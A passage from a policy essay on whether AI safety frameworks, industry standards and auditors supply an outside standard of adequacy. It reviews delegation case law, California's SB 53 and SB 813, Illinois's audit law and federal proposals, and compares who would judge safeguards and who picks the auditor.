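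The court rejected this interpretation because it would have let a private association block new state rules by withdrawing from a publishing agreement. It added that the legislature could adopt an existing edition of a private code but not its future revisions. The commission could still decide whether to adopt each new edition.

In *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), the California Court of Appeal allowed a much more automatic reference to an outside body's findings. Under Proposition 65, California lists chemicals that cause cancer, relying partly on findings by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). After IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, the state proposed to list it, and Monsanto sued. The court rejected the company's claim of unlawful delegation, and the state Supreme Court declined to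 hear the case, according to NRDC's *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65*.

But IARC is an intergovernmental agency, so the case offers little guidance on industry groups. Monsanto had also relied on a clause in California's constitution that bars ballot measures from giving a named private corporation any function or power. According to the National Law Review, the court held that IARC was not a private corporation. The clause does not apply to SB 53, which the legislature passed without a public vote, but it could invalidate a ballot initiative that put a named private company in charge of AI standards.

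Some commentators want stricter limits. The Federalist Society's *Burgers with a Side of Bias* argues that California acted unlawfully when it created a council of restaurant and labour representatives to regulate fast-food wages and working conditions, because the members have a financial interest in the outcome. That council at least represents both employers and workers, whereas AI developers could agree on best practice without the consent of anyone their models might harm.

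### Does SB 53 delegate anything?

No court had answered this question by early December 2026. What follows is reasoning from the older cases, not settled law.

SB 53 can be read as letting each company bind only itself. The main objection in *Carter Coal* was that some producers gained power over their competitors, because the coal agreement bound producers who had never signed it. A developer that writes a framework gains no such power. Hughes's point about "events" is still relevant, because publishing a framework brings a legal duty into effect, though only for that developer.

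On this reading, a framework resembles a contract or a licence condition, though neither comparison is exact. The other party to a contract can refuse weak terms, and a licensing agency normally writes or at least approves the conditions. California does not refuse weak frameworks, and it does not write or approve them. If a court did treat the frameworks as delegated law, the lack of agency approval would be a serious problem for the state.

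The outcome would then depend largely on what the court considered the fundamental issue. The legislature itself decided that developers must publish their safety plans and keep to them, but it left developers to decide how safe a model must be, so the state would have a stronger case if the court treated the publication duty as fundamental. The act's stated purpose, transparency, favours the state. So does *Kugler*, in which the court said it would intervene only if a legislature had totally abdicated its power. The most likely challenger would be a developer facing a fine, which would have to argue that the law gave it too much freedom.

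The other reading concerns the phrase "industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches such practices. Suppose four large developers agree that every new model needs a certain expensive test, and a fifth thinks the test is useless. The fifth could publish its reasons for rejecting the test, so this reading is weak under the present wording. It would become much stronger if the legislature changed "approaches" to "complies with", because the fifth developer would then have to adopt the test and its competitors would be writing its legal duties, much as the large coal producers did.

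The federal rule against delegating Congress's power does not restrict state legislatures. But in *Carter Coal* the Supreme Court also relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds the states too. The Court cited two earlier cases in which it had struck down city ordinances that let property owners restrict what their neighbours could build.

A California court might also find *Kugler* hard to apply to a duty to follow industry consensus. Los Angeles had its own reason to keep salaries reasonable, while developers under competitive pressure have a reason to keep safeguards cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic also plainly wrote their SB 53 frameworks in response to the statute. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was not a response to it, so that policy would better fit the footnote about independent sources.

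### Harmonised standards as EU law

The EU's main limit on delegation comes from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that an institution could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under its own supervision, and not broad discretion over policy.

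Harmonised standards are usually thought to respect this limit because companies are free to ignore them and the Commission decides whether to cite them. That argument is easier to make for a standard on the strength of lift cables than for one on recruitment software, whose drafters may have to decide how much bias is tolerable.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published its reference in the Official Journal. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The seller's duties depended partly on an Irish version of the European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret that standard. The Court agreed to answer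 because it considered the standard part of EU law.

Because of this status, a national court hearing an AI Act dispute between a provider and a regulator can ask the Court of Justice what EN 18286 requires, so the committee that wrote the standard does not have the last word. The Commission is also responsible for the standards it cites. If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to one, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. It is less clear how closely the Court would examine a standard's technical content if someone argued that the standard was too weak.

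The Court also held that the Irish judges did not have to treat stone as fit for sale under Irish contract law just because it met the standard. This resembles the American rule that following an industry standard does not settle a negligence case.

The Code of Practice is not a harmonised standard, but under Article 56 of the AI Act the Commission may approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The EU courts could review such an act.

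### Paying to read the law

Private standards bodies often hold copyright in their texts and sell copies to fund their work. California's *Health and Safety Code section 18928.1* lets the state cite a model building code but not reprint it unless the publisher agrees. A builder may therefore need both the state's amendments and the private code to understand the rules. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that several state laws mention, costs about 200 Swiss francs.

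Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have improved public access to standards used in law without abolishing copyright. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three standards bodies had sued a non-profit group for posting their standards online. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use, a defence to a copyright claim. The standards bodies could not show that 15 years of free posting had harmed their sales. Many customers still wanted the newest editions, which governments had often not yet adopted.

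The same group, with an Irish organisation called Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overruled the Commission in case C-588/21 P. It held that the public interest in reading the standards outweighed those commercial interests because the standards formed part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, and it did not order the Commission to publish every standard in the Official Journal, but people can now use the ruling to request harmonised standards.

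If free access does reduce sales, standards bodies will need other funding, and money from the companies they write rules for could make them less independent. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports American accounting standards, is one alternative.

Developers' safety frameworks cost nothing to read, but the public cannot see the passages a company has redacted.

### Private control and circular content

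These doctrines mainly concern who makes the final decision, and a public body can make the final decision on a circular rule. California's prevailing wage law, for example, requires contractors on public works to pay at least the general local rate for similar work, which depends on what employers in the area already pay. The state Supreme Court upheld the law in 1932 and later relied on that decision in *Kugler*. A Kentucky court gave a good reason for accepting a similar law: workers and employers bargain over wages from opposite sides, so the result is likely to be fair. AI developers, by contrast, can agree on a common safeguard without bargaining with the public.

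In a 2022 case about cigarettes, the Court of Justice considered a law that required the use of a private standards body's measuring method. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the method understated how much tar and nicotine smokers inhale, and that the tobacco industry had helped write it. The Court held that the industry's participation did not by itself invalidate the law's reference to the method. It also held that the unpublished standards could not bind the general public, though they could bind tobacco companies that had access to them.

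The doctrines help with one of the earlier tests of independence, whether someone can change a rule without the companies' consent. A public agency with the final say can reject a weak industry code, and under the California building case a private author cannot veto the agency's choice. But after *Consumers' Research*, even an agency that approves every code it receives probably satisfies the federal rule.

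The footnote in *Kugler* comes closest to a rule against circular content, because it treats a source's independence from the statute as a reason to uphold the reference. But the court did not require that independence. A legislature could therefore probably enact, in its own words, that a model is safe enough if its safeguards match those of most other developers. This would delegate little or nothing to any private body, and all the developers could still be unsafe.

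## Can auditors, regulators or standards bodies supply an outside standard?

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will try 200 times to get each new model to help make a pathogen, and that it will release the model only if its content filter blocks at least 90 per cent of the attempts. If staff make all 200 attempts, the filter blocks 184 (92 per cent), and the developer releases the model, then the developer has fully followed its framework.

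In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own framework. The auditor would read the test logs, recount the blocked attempts, confirm that the right executive approved the release, and report that the company had complied.

In an adequacy audit, the outsider judges whether the framework is good enough. This auditor would notice that an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has an 8 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and the company may close the account, but the filter is still weak protection against a patient attacker.

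The adequacy auditor still needs a limit to compare that figure with. She could take it from a statute or a regulator. But if she looks at what other developers require of their filters and finds that most also accept 90 per cent, she will probably approve the framework. In that case the circular deference has moved from the law to the auditor, who has no independent standard even if she is entirely independent of the company.

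### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of advanced AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

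From 1 January 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, requires the auditor to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks. That section also covers reports on new models and false statements. The auditor must also describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge.

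The auditor recommends ways for the developer to comply more reliably. The report does not have to address whether the developer's thresholds or safeguards are strong enough, so the developer with the 90 per cent rule would get a clean report. The NYU center accepts this as a modest start because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but it urges other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

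A compliance audit would still have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders were arguing about OpenAI's conduct while the company held most of the evidence. Under the Illinois bill, the auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Because the audit is yearly, the auditor would often discover a breach only after the model's release.

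Vague promises are a bigger obstacle. The NYU center cites a framework that says the company "may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that a company had broken that promise. Developers already have a reason to write such sentences because they can be fined for breaking their promises, and the prospect of a bad audit report gives them another.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the engrossed text, it may also redact the copy it sends to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, so the officials who enforce the law could see less than the auditor did.

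### A profession that hardly exists

The Illinois bill bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year, but the payment may not depend on the results. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

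Finding a competent auditor may be harder than finding an independent one. The bill requires auditors to have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and to conduct audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". James and Chase Malackowski complained in The Korea Times that this describes "a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written controls but lack experience with advanced models. Specialised testing groups understand the models, but they test them instead of certifying compliance, and many do research with the companies they would have to audit.

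The two men co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if legislators agreed with them. They also overstate the statute when they write that it forbids research relationships. The engrossed text forbids financial interests, which a research partnership need not involve. But their main complaint is sound. "Generally accepted" became a usable phrase in accounting because the SEC recognised a particular body's standards. No body has that role for audits of AI frameworks, so the practices of the first few auditors may determine what counts as generally accepted.

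Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature for this reason. The NYU center replied that the 2028 start date leaves time to train auditors and develop methods, and that the requirement will create demand for both.

California's experience supports the reply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists seven bills, including SB 53, that contained an audit requirement in at least one version of their text. By the time of the hearing, the state had not enacted any such requirement for AI. Business groups opposing a related bill had described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". Few firms will train auditors before a law creates work for them, so a legislature that waits for the profession to develop before requiring audits could wait a long time.

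The Malackowskis compare the present with 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which later became Underwriters Laboratories. In their account, someone first learns to measure a danger, and then a profession forms around the measurement. An electrical tester can find out whether a wire overheats. AI auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

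### Registered and designated auditors in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to regulate the new profession of AI auditing. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

The first, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies information such as certifications, the laws it audits against, and a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST.

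AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than those in the Illinois bill. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, during the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as in a compliance audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register.

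SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors. The agency may designate as an "independent verification organization" an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. An organisation with that expertise could judge whether a content filter is adequate, as well as check a company's paperwork. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods to the agency. The agency decides whether the applicant qualifies, but the act does not set a level of safety that the applicant must apply.

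So the verification organisation could calculate the 57 per cent figure for the weak filter, but it would have to decide for itself whether that was acceptable. Another designated organisation might decide differently. The developer chooses which of them to hire, if either, and pays it at "reasonable market rates".

Some of the criteria for auditors may come from the AI companies. When the agency decides who qualifies, it must consider existing standards and best practices, including those published by AI developers, government and academics. It must later revise its criteria as appropriate to reflect "widely recognized industry standards" and emerging best practices. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency does not have to adopt any of their recommendations, so whether circular deference occurs depends on its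 staff, who must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027.

If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could therefore consider the audit and still find the developer negligent, much as it could with an ISO certificate. According to Mondaq, the clause suggests that an audit may count in a company's favour. But the clause mentions only that an audit took place, not its result. A plaintiff could presumably use an unfavourable report to show that the developer knew about the weakness that led to the harm.

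### How SB 813 changed

The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, and its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, ended up with something quite different from their first proposal. The summaries that CalMatters reproduces show the main stages:

1. In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If one of them had certified a model, the developer would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage.
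2. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and told the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for the certifiers' plans.
3. By June 2026 the bill had no such presumption. A state commission would have written two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety.
4. The final act dropped the commission and both tiers, and left verification organisations to propose their own methods.

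The first version would have given private certifiers great influence. An organization applying to be a certifier had to present a plan that ensured "acceptable" mitigation of risk, so it would have proposed what was acceptable. Its certificate could then have defeated an injured person's claim. Developers would have had a reason to pay for the certificate even if nobody trusted it, as bond issuers had with credit ratings, and competing certifiers might have won customers by being lenient.

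The legislature dealt with most of that danger by removing the defence, but it also removed the commission, which could have supplied an outside standard. Under the June draft, the commission would have written criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its uses and the severity and likelihood of harm. That wording is vague, but a public body would have had to decide what it meant. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, had praised the draft because the commission would set standards and independent auditors would apply them.

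Two trade groups had criticised the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and court review. TechNet warned that California's standards might conflict with those of other states.

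The Chamber was right about procedure, and a commission of seven would have needed a large staff. The Chamber's preference for established bodies is less convincing for catastrophic risk. The European standards bodies were late with their standards for the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on risk. Such bodies could provide useful tests and methods for auditors, but somebody else would have to set the limit.

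The Office of Senator McNerney calls the final law a "voluntary flexible framework".

### California's next step

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which brought forward the deadline for the criteria on verification organisations by eight months. He also told the Government Operations Agency to set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, and asked it to study stronger measures, including verification organisations that work inside developers' laboratories and independent checks on frameworks, model reports and risk assessments.

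Under the order, those checks would follow "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". A private auditor would therefore decide which standards were adequate, and might also apply them to a paying client.

The agency's recommendations in November moved away from this idea. Under its plan, the state would set mandatory baseline standards and refer to national and international ones. Verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, examine models throughout development, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal policy on technical standards divides the work in a similar way.

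The agency also addressed the "soft pressure" that Saurous described. It recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself. If the state made those assignments, a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with next year's work.

Two of the recommendations would allow the state to act without judging a framework. One would let it cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and the other would let it order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. Developers could challenge a shutdown order in court. The test for a shutdown doesn't depend on what other developers do, so all of them could fail it at once. But it applies only in an emergency and would not specify in advance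 how strong a developer's filter has to be.

None of this is law. California's legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Who would set the level under federal law?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Members of Congress have also made proposals, but in November the Governor of California was still accusing the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight.

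Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations and could suspend or revoke their licences. Every large developer would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year to check its compliance and assess whether its framework, governance and response to risks are adequate.

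On paper, this draft requires more than Illinois's law because it includes an adequacy audit. But the center's standards for AI systems would be voluntary. Unless another part of the bill set a required level, the licensed organisation would have to choose one, and an inexperienced auditor might choose whatever most developers already did. The center would review audit results and could refer problems to the Attorney General, so a public body would have a chance to notice if auditors had become too lenient.

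In the same month, June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should block a release that failed to meet "high standards of safety". In 2024 the company had argued that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should be tested against, and that governments and companies would have to learn by trying.

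Under the accompanying framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, an independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review. The evaluator would have to state whether it disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of each risk, and the developer generally could not stop it from publishing its concerns. Readers would then have a second opinion on how large each risk was, but the passages the committee quotes do not give the evaluator a limit on how much risk is tolerable.

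ARI's plan gives the most direct answer to who would have authority. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for developers' frameworks in five areas of risk, and government examiners would check each framework against those standards. The plan would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These developers could contribute evidence but would not write the standards.

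Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers might eventually check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is adequate. The regulator would use its own judgement instead of "averaging industry custom". If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could later require it of all developers. A favourable examination would not protect a developer from liability.

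The regulator also could not let the required margin of safety fall from one review to the next, though it could change technical rules as safety research improved. ARI's rule would prevent the decline in the five-firm illustration, where the legal requirement fell when firms aimed a little below it. The rule might also discourage a developer from demonstrating a costly safeguard, because the regulator could then make it compulsory, although a developer that already had the safeguard might want its competitors to pay for it too.

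ARI leaves the regulator to set the limit on catastrophic risk, through updated standards that would draw partly on developers' published commitments. If those commitments were the only detailed evidence available, the standards could be close to existing practice. Unlike under SB 53, however, the regulator could reject the commitments, and all the companies could be in breach at the same time.

A government decision does not guarantee a clear standard. According to ARI, the Trump administration has regularly been preventing releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers are subject to outside review but have no published rule to tell them what they must do to pass.

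| Arrangement | Status | Who would decide whether safeguards are adequate? | Who picks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California, SB 813 as enacted | Law, but audits are voluntary | The verification organisation, if a developer hires one | The developer |
| California, SB 813 as of June 2026 | Replaced by the enacted version | A state commission, through its standards | The developer |
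| California's November recommendations | Proposal | The state | Possibly the state |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | The verification organisation, under federal supervision | The developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | The evaluator gives a public opinion | The developer |
| ARI's plan | Proposal | A federal regulator | The government examines first; later, it and the developer would each choose a verifier |

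### Money and staff

Illinois and California both let developers pay auditors directly, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This condition prevents the most direct way of buying a favorable audit, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. That hope is hard to prove and may influence even honest auditors.

ARI would collect developers' fees in a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. It would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, rotate verifiers, and restrict moves between verifiers and the companies they examine. Anthropic also suggests public money or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on a single developer. A compulsory fee already supports American accounting standards similarly. A cap would be difficult to meet at first because verifiers would have so few customers. If six developers shared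 the cost of one verifier equally, each would supply about 17 per cent of its income, so the verifier could not operate under a 10 per cent cap. ARI would therefore adjust the cap to the size of the market.

The government could avoid these conflicts by doing the examinations itself, as ARI proposes for the first phase. Its examiners would test models and continuously supervise companies' safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The government would need special authority over hiring and pay, since it would compete with the laboratories for the same few experts.

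ARI thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously as the industry grows. With six developers and five areas of risk, one round would require 30 examinations. In ARI's second phase, a private verifier would repeat each one alongside the government, bringing the total to 60. The private examinations would add capacity and give the regulator results to compare with its own.

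In the third phase, two private verifiers would do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations in every area, so that it could repeat a verifier's tests and notice mistakes. ARI would move to this phase only in areas where officials certified that enough qualified verifiers existed. Without enough verifiers, the government would have to keep doing the work, and Congress would have to keep paying for the staff.
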